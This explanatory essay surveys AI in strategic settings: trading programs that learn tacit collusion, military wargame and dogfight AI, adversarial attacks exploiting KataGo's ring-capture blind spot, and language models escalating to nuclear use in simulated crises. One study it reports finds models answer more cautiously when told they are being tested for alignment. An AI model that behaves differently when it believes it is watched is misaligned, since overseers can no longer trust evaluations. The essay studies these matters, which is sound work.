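The argument that rivals compete profits away assumes that they compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated trading programs learned to trade less aggressively, and all earned more as a result.

In an invented example of the temptation, two traders both know that an asset is worth $24 more than its current price. Each unit either of them buys raises the price they both pay by $1.

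| Units bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 and 6 | $72 | $72 |
| 9 and 6 | $81 | $54 |

The competitive outcome, a Nash equilibrium, is for each trader to buy 8 units. If both buy only 6, they each earn 12.5% more, but either could then gain by buying 9. They can keep to 6 only if something discourages them from buying more.

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the estimated value Q of each action in each situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

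new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Two programs trade an asset, each choosing among 15 order sizes. Each receives the asset's true value, its value in the previous period and the previous price, but no information about the other program. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price. The programs begin by trying order sizes at random and gradually shift to those with the highest estimated profits. The number α, which controls how fast they learn, is set at 0.01, and ρ, the weight they give to future profits, is set at 0.95.

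When there were few random orders and many investors who ignored news, the programs learned a form of punishment. If the previous price had moved too far, suggesting that somebody had traded aggressively, both programs traded aggressively for a period or two. The threat of this response kept their orders small, and they earned about 10% more than in competition. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

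With many random orders, prices no longer revealed who had traded aggressively, but the programs still traded cautiously. A large order loses a lot of money if the random orders happen to go the same way. The program then gives large orders a low value and rarely tries them again, so it does not correct the estimate. If a large order makes money by luck, the program repeats it and soon corrects its estimate. Over time, both programs abandon many large orders that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", though it raises the programs' joint profits.

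Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is somewhat persuasive when the behaviour comes from a learning error, because a rival firm with a better algorithm could then place larger orders and take the profit without being punished.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether trading programs punish a rival that cheats on a cartel. They copied a running market, forced one program to trade more aggressively in the copy and watched how the other responded. In their main trading test, Q-learning programs closed 86% of the gap between competition and a perfect cartel, but the second program did not react to the cheating. The cheating program gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. With less random trading, the other program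 did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. In a separate game where firms set prices for customers, the same kind of program answered a price cut with a larger one, which shows that the test can detect punishment.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tran and Yu's market has no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues also found no punishment without a strong presence of such investors.

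Tran and Yu then trained small language models by self-play in the trading market. One learned to order exactly as many units as the value stated in its prompt. At one level of random trading, this earned about as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it was the only trader. Its high profits in self-play were therefore not evidence that it had learned anything about its rival.

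Much of this might not happen in a real market. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. At one trade a second during American trading hours, that would take between about 3.5 and 8,500 years. Hao Yang, who discussed their paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a 2025 workshop, asked whether a firm would have enough observations to train such a program when market conditions keep changing.

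A firm could train its trading program in a simulator, which Dou and colleagues point out hedge funds already do for order execution. But the programs in their experiments learned together in the same market, while competing firms would normally train theirs separately. In Diplomacy, DORA agents from separate training runs learned to cooperate only with agents from their own run. Trading programs that learned restraint by training with copies of themselves might similarly lose it when they met another firm's programs.

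## Military wargames: expert play inside a simulator

Armed forces have long used computer wargames, in which software stores the map, the forces and the rules for what each unit can see and hit. A simulated battle resembles Go more than a market does in most respects. Two opposing sides choose from a set of orders defined by the software, the designers decide what counts as winning, and losses do no real damage. Unlike in Go, each side can hide its units, but players also hide information from each other in Stratego. Expert play inside such a simulator should therefore be mostly an engineering problem.

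One engineering problem is speed. Ataraxos needed about 160 million practice games to master Stratego. If a simulated carrier battle took a minute to run, that many battles would take about 300 years on one computer, or nearly four months on a thousand.

### Strategy Robot

In early 2018, a year after Libratus's victory at poker, Tuomas Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's methods for governments. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) mentions wargames and the simulations that planners use to explore strategy. In August 2018, the company received a two-year contract with the US Army worth up to $10 million. Quartz's *A poker AI that beats world class players funded by Facebook* reports that the Army also funded more basic research, giving Sandholm's university laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years because it was interested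 in the underlying mathematics.

The contract shows that the Army thought the methods were worth trying. Neither the Army nor the company appears to have published results from it, so outsiders don't know whether the software beat experienced officers or influenced a plan.

### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The best-known public result comes from a much smaller fight, between two aircraft. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The program from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 aircraft, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. On 20 August it beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the contest.

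Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. He had watched the program's earlier fights and tried to evade its very aggressive attacks. This kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot. If the two were equally matched, the program would win 5–0 only once in 32 matches, so luck is a poor explanation. However, the match involved only one pilot, who could not feel his aircraft turn.

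The program also had an advantage that it would lose in a real fight. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* notes that a machine has perfect information in a simulation. The simulator gave the program the exact positions and movements of both aircraft, while Banger had to look around for his opponent. Small errors matter in gunnery because, at 3,000 feet, an aim that is off by one degree misses by 52 feet, slightly more than the length of an F-16. The program also tended to fly straight at its opponent and fire head-on, which human pilots are not allowed to do in training because the aircraft could collide. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat.

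DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI programs in control of the X-62A, an F-16 modified to carry experimental flight software. In less than a year they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The programs had to follow the safety rules for human training flights. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA has not said which side won.

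The flights show that engineers could move such programs from a simulator to a real aircraft. The physics of flight is well understood, and a program that measures the aircraft's position many times a second can correct small errors, as the fusion controllers did. But these fights were planned encounters at close range, so they tested flying and aiming much more than finding an enemy.

### The tests of 2026

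Strategy Robot's software is now being tested publicly in something closer to a military campaign. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online contest run by Marine Corps University, in which people play against the company's program in Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame for military users. The scenarios include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The Marine Corps says the program does not follow a script and revises its plans during the game. The contest is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and the organisers had published no results by early December.

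Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could all apply, so a win for the program would mean more if the organisers also reported how good its opponents were. They would also need to report whether the program sees only what a human player sees and how quickly it gives orders, because it can attend to every ship at once and might win through speed without having a better plan.

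More evidence comes from GhostPlay@Sea, a German project led by the naval technology company Atlas Elektronik. Its partners include the armed forces' university in Hamburg, the AI company 21strategies and several arms manufacturers. According to Rozouvan's *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project*, the project is meant to help develop and test tactics, including the use of swarms of uncrewed boats and aircraft. In November 2026 the partners presented results from more than 5,000 simulated fights. They had varied each side's equipment and weapons, and an AI-controlled enemy could adapt its behaviour and develop its own tactics.

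*First test* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the AI learned to destroy armed speedboats first, because they were the greatest danger, and to stop using weapons that didn't work. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), which appears to describe the same simulations, reports that results depended less on the number or quality of individual craft than on how well their capabilities worked together. It also reports that tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

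A language model may have read a great deal about naval warfare, but a specialised agent can try a tactic in the simulator, lose and try another. This practice probably gave the specialised agents an advantage. Their success shows that they suited this simulator better, but the ranking could change at sea if the simulator were wrong about something important. The partners say that a first test has taken place off the Danish coast, but Monroy could not establish which technology they tested.

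### When the simulator is wrong

*Thinking before sinking* is a 2025 report by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, three people involved in GhostPlay. According to Monroy, it found that defenders who only defended often failed, and that an early, coordinated attack on the threatening vessels greatly improved their chances. That may be good advice, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about the defenders' weapons.

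A simple model of missile combat, published in 1995 by the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, shows how strongly. If A attacking vessels each fire m accurate missiles at B ships, each ship can stop d of them, and h hits put a ship out of action, the number of ships lost is

(mA − dB) / h

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of B. In an invented example, six missile boats with two missiles each attack three frigates, and two hits disable a frigate. The frigates can wait for the attack, or strike early and sink three of the boats before they fire.

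| Missiles each frigate can stop | Frigates lost if they wait | Frigates lost if they strike early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Striking early saves the whole force if each frigate can stop two missiles, but if each can stop four, it saves nothing and exposes the frigates to other threats. A program trained with either number would learn the right tactic for that number, but it could not learn which number is true from a billion more practice battles.

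The Naval Review criticised an earlier GhostPlay simulation on this point, in which a frigate escorts a tanker past fast attack craft. The reviewer praised the attack craft for not all chasing the target at once, and the frigate for manoeuvring aggressively and aiming at the most dangerous craft first. But the frigate seemed to have only a largely ineffective gun and a few short-range missiles, with no long-range anti-ship missiles and no defensive missiles. A frigate with such weak defences belongs near the top of the table, where waiting is fatal. If the later scenarios armed the defenders in the same way, the advice to attack early may depend more on that choice than on how naval warfare works.

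Designers also have to decide how the enemy will behave. *Are You REDy?*, an article about GhostPlay, argues that surprise in war often comes from a force's failure to model its enemy properly. GhostPlay therefore uses a simulated enemy that learns its own tactics. Such an enemy should expose plans that work only against a predictable opponent, but it still has only the weapons and aims that its designers gave it.

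The organisers of Global 21, a wargame at the US Naval War College with more than 700 participants, used simulation software to work out the results of combat. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk write in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that this made the results more accurate. Software can track every missile and apply the same rules to everyone, which a human umpire would struggle to do over nine 20-hour days. But however detailed the simulation is, if one of its rules is wrong, the software will apply that rule just as consistently.

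A navy can check some of its assumptions by firing its own missiles at targets. It can also vary d during training, as the fusion researchers did with the properties of their plasma. But the researchers could find realistic ranges by experimenting on their own machine, whereas a navy cannot test an enemy's newest missile and may not know it exists.

Morale is even harder to model. In 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, several times as many as the Taliban, though some existed only on the payroll. A simulator based on that number and the assumption that these forces would fight would probably have predicted a government victory. In the second week of August, American officials told reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days, and it fell that same week. Human experts had misjudged morale too, so the problem is not specific to AI.

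Supply is easier to calculate, but the simulator has to include it. A program trained with simulated tanks that never run out of fuel will learn to send them too far. Russian columns stalled on the way to Kyiv in 2022 partly because they ran short of fuel and food.

Once a war has begun, it provides the missing data. Monroy reports that Germany signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine in April 2026 on sharing defence data. This data could be used to train such systems, but apparently none from the battlefield had reached Germany by November. Faulty assumptions about weapons and supply are therefore partly an implementation barrier that shrinks as a war goes on. They are most dangerous at the start, before anyone has seen the two forces fight.

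### When the enemy looks for weaknesses

Even if the simulator were perfect, an opponent who studied the program could still find ways to beat it. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where simulator errors cannot explain the program's losses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that work against this particular opponent. The researchers could run the network on any position, but the method does not need its weights.

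Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

So they trained another attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used 10 million simulations per move,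 which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat anyone.

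Self-play left this weakness in place because strong players rarely build such rings. Suppose a program loses every game that reaches a certain kind of position, but only one practice game in 10,000 gets there. Fixing the fault would improve its practice results by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position will win every time.

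KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated between training an attacker and repairing KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can take in the whole board at once. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, explains that most Go programs used networks that process the board in small patches, which might make a large ring hard to recognise.

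The table shows the results of attackers trained against each version.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
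| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some kind of ring. The rings look only slightly different to a human, and even a novice can learn to defend against them, but each repair seemed to cover only the rings KataGo had practised on. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. An attacker using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

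The repairs did increase the computing power needed for an attack. A new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks for those nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the weaknesses, so a more efficient way to find attacks would allow many more rounds. People avoid the trap easily, so it is a limit of ordinary self-play rather than a fundamental one. It is still unclear whether enough training against attackers would remove it.

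KataGo itself switched to a transformer design in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it now makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. However, the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate suggests that the new design alone will not be enough to prevent such attacks. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator lists circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of Go programs.

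These attackers could practise as often as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo, which a wartime enemy might not be able to do. An enemy would have to steal a combat program, capture a drone that carried it or learn from real battles. Without a copy to practise on, the attacker did far worse, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people who understood the trick beat both.

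Methods from poker and Stratego may hold up better, because they are designed to find strategies that no opponent can exploit. Both teams of Go researchers suggest trying them, and Strategy Robot's software comes from this line of research. But a simulated campaign is far too large to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win, so the practical test is to let capable people search for weaknesses. Libratus's opponents did so every evening for 20 days. Mindgame is due to last four months, and its players will have a language model to help them review their games. If the same people can play the program repeatedly and compare notes, they will have a good chance of finding any weakness as simple as KataGo's.

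## International crises: few precedents and no agreed list of options

A combat simulator defines the weapons, the possible orders and what counts as winning, though its model of how well a missile works may be inaccurate. In an international crisis, a government has to decide whether to fight at all, and nobody has written down everything it could do or what each outcome would be worth.

The Cuban missile crisis is a good test of whether anyone could list the options in an international crisis, because historians know it unusually well. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. He consulted a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, and secretly recorded many of their meetings. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade to keep out further weapons. Six days later the Soviet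 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

### Writing the crisis down as a game

To train a program on this crisis by self-play, someone would have to fill in the entries below.

| Entry | A simple version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Players | The United States and the Soviet Union | Cuba, Turkey, rival advisers and local commanders |
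| Options | Do nothing, blockade, air strike, invasion | The settlement that ended the crisis |
| Hidden facts | How far each leader would go | Soviet nuclear weapons that American officials did not know about |
| Payoffs | A gain for removing the missiles, a loss for war | How large each should be |
| End point | 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed | The end of the blockade in November and the removal of the missiles from Turkey in April 1963 |

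A game with only two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, is too simple a model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had just urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike, while other advisers preferred a blockade. The set of players also depends on how one explains a government's behaviour. In 1971 the political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to show that one can explain such behaviour as the choice of a single actor, as the product of organisations following their routines, or as the result of bargaining between officials.

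American planners could hardly have assigned odds to some of the hidden facts. American intelligence estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 43,000. Former American officials learned only in 1992 that these troops also had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads, many of them for use against an invasion force. To model the crisis in Harsanyi's terms, somebody would have had to include a garrison armed in this way among the possible types.

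Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about the payoffs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said on the first day that he did not see the missiles as a military problem, and the military chiefs strongly disagreed. Historians still argue about whether Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba or to catch up with the larger US nuclear arsenal. If he valued keeping the missiles at 5, a US promise not to invade Cuba would have been enough by itself to get them removed if he valued it at 8, but not if he valued it at 2.

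The price of war is harder still. Suppose removing the missiles is worth 1, leaving them in place is worth 0, and war costs L. A policy that removes the missiles unless it leads to war, with probability p, is worth

(1 − p) − pL

If L is 100, the policy is worthwhile when the risk of war is below about 1%, and if L is 10,000, when it is below about 0.01%. According to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. At one in three, the blockade is worthwhile under the formula only if L is less than 2, which few people would accept for a nuclear war. But Kennedy also thought doing nothing was dangerous, because he expected Khrushchev to move against West Berlin next. So the value of leaving the missiles in place depends on a further crisis, which would have to be modelled with its own players, options and payoffs.

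The score also depends on the end point. On 28 October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis looked like an American victory. A later end point would bring in the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey, and perhaps the Soviet nuclear build-up of the following years.

An engineer could settle all these questions by choosing payoffs, and self-play would then find a good strategy for the resulting game. But no experiment could show that the payoffs were right, because the disagreement is partly about what people ought to want. The goal is in this respect undefined, which fundamentally limits any method that claims to find the best policy, though human leaders also have to act without agreed payoffs. A program could still help by solving the game for many sets of payoffs and reporting which policies do well under most of them.

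### How the settlement got onto the list

On the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers mainly discussed ways to attack: a strike on the missiles alone, a wider air strike or an invasion. They mentioned a blockade only as an addition to an air strike. That evening, McNamara proposed a blockade with open surveillance of Cuba as a separate option. Since a blockade is an act of war under international law, the administration called it a "quarantine" and applied it only to offensive weapons, so ships carrying food and fuel could pass. These details made the policy less provocative, but listing the option simply as "blockade" would have left them out.

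The missile trade took longer. Several people had suggested giving up the missiles in Turkey, and on 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded it. Most of ExComm objected that a public trade would look like abandoning an ally under threat. That evening Kennedy met a smaller group. To get round the objection, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that the president's brother Robert tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months, as long as the Soviet side kept quiet about it. Most of ExComm never heard of this promise. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. For more than two decades, therefore, a dataset based on the official American account would have recorded a successful threat without the concession that came with it.

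The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on threats and bargaining influenced nuclear strategy, remarked that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, includes a "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of using language models in open-ended wargames. Self-play cannot solve this problem. Regret minimization can teach a poker program that it should have bluffed, because bluffing is in the rules, but it cannot compute regret for an option that nobody included in the game.

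Language models can at least propose options beyond those they are given. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. A sample of the questions included "None of the above", and any model that chose it was asked to write its own recommendation. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers about other nuclear topics. On arms control, where the only listed options were to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

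Most of the 40 proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and the experts who reviewed them could usually match each proposal to an answer on the list. Rusk's suggestion also added a new condition to an old option, so such proposals are not necessarily unimaginative. The lack of a complete list therefore limits AlphaGo's method, and language models partly overcome this limit. But Kennedy could not have used a checker like Lean to find out whether Khrushchev would accept the secret promise.

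### Too few crises

Suppose a program must estimate from past crises how often a certain policy leads to war, and the policy was followed in 20 comparable crises without a war. If the risk in each crisis is p, the chance of seeing no war in 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 crises without a war do not rule out a risk of one in seven.

Comparing two policies takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

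n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases of each policy.

| Outcome | Rate under one policy | Rate under the other | Cases needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| Rival backs down | 40% | 50% | 385 |
| Rival backs down | 30% | 60% | 40 |

The International Crisis Behavior dataset, a standard source, covers roughly 500 crises since the end of the First World War, or about five a year. At that rate, collecting the 2,280 cases needed for the first comparison would take more than 450 years, even if every crisis counted as comparable, and few do. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, compares language models' choices with those of governments in this dataset, using territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015.

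The table's last row shows that researchers can still use historical cases to detect large effects on common outcomes. The difference between a 2% and a 4% risk of nuclear war matters far more but is much harder to detect, and gathering cases faster would require more frequent crises, which nobody would want.

### The policies nobody tried

Even 2,280 cases would not be enough unless governments chose their policies at random. In the invented example below, the risk of war is 2% in a mild crisis and 20% in a severe one, whether the government negotiates or makes threats. But governments make threats more often when a crisis is severe.

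| | Governments negotiated | Governments made threats |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crises | 80 | 20 |
| Severe crises | 20 | 80 |
| Expected wars | 5.6 | 16.4 |

A program trained on these totals would rate threats as almost three times as dangerous as negotiation. It could avoid this mistake by comparing crises of similar severity, provided that the records show how severe each one was. But leaders also act on private intelligence and personal impressions that may be missing from the dataset. If they threaten mainly when they privately expect the rival to yield, the data will instead make threats look safer than they are.

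Unlike a broker testing trading programs, a government cannot choose at random between a blockade and an invasion, and once it has chosen one, it never sees what the other would have led to. The discovery of the Soviet warheads makes an invasion of Cuba look much more dangerous than it did in 1962, but it does not show whether a Soviet commander would have fired them. No amount of computing power can determine that, because the invasion never happened.

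Kennedy's advisers had the same problem and almost no statistics. They relied on analogies and moral arguments, such as Robert Kennedy's comparison of a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. The models relied on their general training instead of self-play, so the results provide little evidence about AlphaGo's method.

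In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same language model. On each of 14 days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from friendly visits to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations. They scored actions for escalation, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attacks.

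All five models escalated at some point, often suddenly, even in the neutral setting, where the simulation began without a conflict. In that setting, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any setting. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions used them in about 7% of its actions. But the instructions for some nations included a wish to change the world order, so even the neutral setting contained conflicting goals.

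*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models simulated similar teams in separate games. Players had 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of these actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, though, the test could have missed moderate differences.

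The simulated discussions were less convincing. Lamparth and colleagues found a "farcical harmony" in them, with little real exchange between the players. The results also did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, a difference that should have mattered a great deal.

These models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer ones in 21 games between two nuclear superpowers. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced its intentions and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of games. Each of the three models filled 14 of the 42 seats, so 7% in the table represents a single case.

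| Model | Nuclear threats or preparations | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the model chose a lesser nuclear action, which a simulated accident then escalated. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

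Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis.

A smaller experiment suggests that the rules of the game may have caused some of this aggression. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), language models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their actions freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received more tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes.

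Other analysts had blamed the models' training texts, which contain more about threats and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their result should still worry anyone who plans to use self-play for crises, because self-play rewards whatever achieves the goal it is given. If the reward counts territory and omits most of the harm war does, a better-trained program will probably be more dangerous.

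### Answers that change

Larger tests show that a model's advice can depend on chance and wording. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied some of the wording and the country the model was advising. They asked eight models each of the resulting questions five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of the escalation cases, and every model recommended an actual strike in less than 2%.

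All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of cases on average) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different forces and policies, but this doesn't justify the disagreement between identical runs.

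In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the probability of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. When the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the overall average fell to 7.3, and every model's own average fell too.

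The models' apparent priorities changed too. Without the added sentence, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. A model that seems cautious in a safety test may therefore give different advice to a general who does not mention a test.

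The inconsistency is probably an implementation barrier, because engineers may be able to make the answers more consistent. But a consistency test would not detect a model that gives the same bad advice every time.

### What simulated crises can show

People who design wargames disagree about whether language models belong in them. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, points out that organisers can usually run a human game only once or twice because it is so expensive. With language models, they can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and study the range of outcomes before any people play. League and Dawson want to go further and treat such games as experiments, with control groups and enough runs to measure an effect. They note that human players also have faults, including acting more readily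 in a game than leaders do in reality.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play like experts in matrix wargames, where players propose actions in their own words and argue about what would happen. Cohen writes that professional designers usually care more about how people reach their decisions than about who wins. A language model has no personal grudges, does not forget as people do, has no experience of wanting to survive, and knows more than any official would.

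Some of Cohen's objections may not last. For example, she doubts that a model can keep a secret, but better training might fix that. Her point about purpose does not depend on how capable the models are. If an organiser wants to learn how American officials would react to a blockade, replacing the officials with a model removes the thing under study, unless the model imitates them accurately. Lamparth and colleagues' findings on pacifists and sociopaths are evidence that the models of 2024 did not. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with people in realistic geopolitical simulations are still scarce.

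Historical crises are hard to use as a check on the imitation because the models were trained on accounts of them. *From Script to Stage* (2025) selected the Cuban missile crisis for a simulation partly because it is well documented and its outcome is known. A model that plays Kennedy and offers a secret missile trade may simply be repeating the historical record. A fair test would need a crisis that began after the model's training ended, and there are even fewer of those than there are crises in the dataset.

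Running more simulations also makes the results more precise, but not more realistic. If 3% of 10,000 simulated crises end in war, the standard error is only 0.17 percentage points. But the 3% is an estimate of how often simulated crises end in war with these models and rules, and the real risk could be 0.3% or 30%.

Simulated crises are more useful for finding flaws in a language model's advice than for choosing a policy. A government considering using a model in a crisis can learn from simulations that the model's advice changes with a deadline or an added sentence. Matlin recommends using open-ended wargames to expose failures in models that might influence decisions. He argues that the results should not inform military plans or crisis decisions unless someone has made a case that using them is safe, and others can check that case. Organisers can also use a model to suggest moves for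 human players to discuss, since a suggestion can be valuable even if the model's estimate of its success is worthless.

### Forecasts that can be scored

One part of crisis management does have a clear score. A forecaster who gives a probability that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month will soon be proved more or less right. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives 50% scores 0.25.

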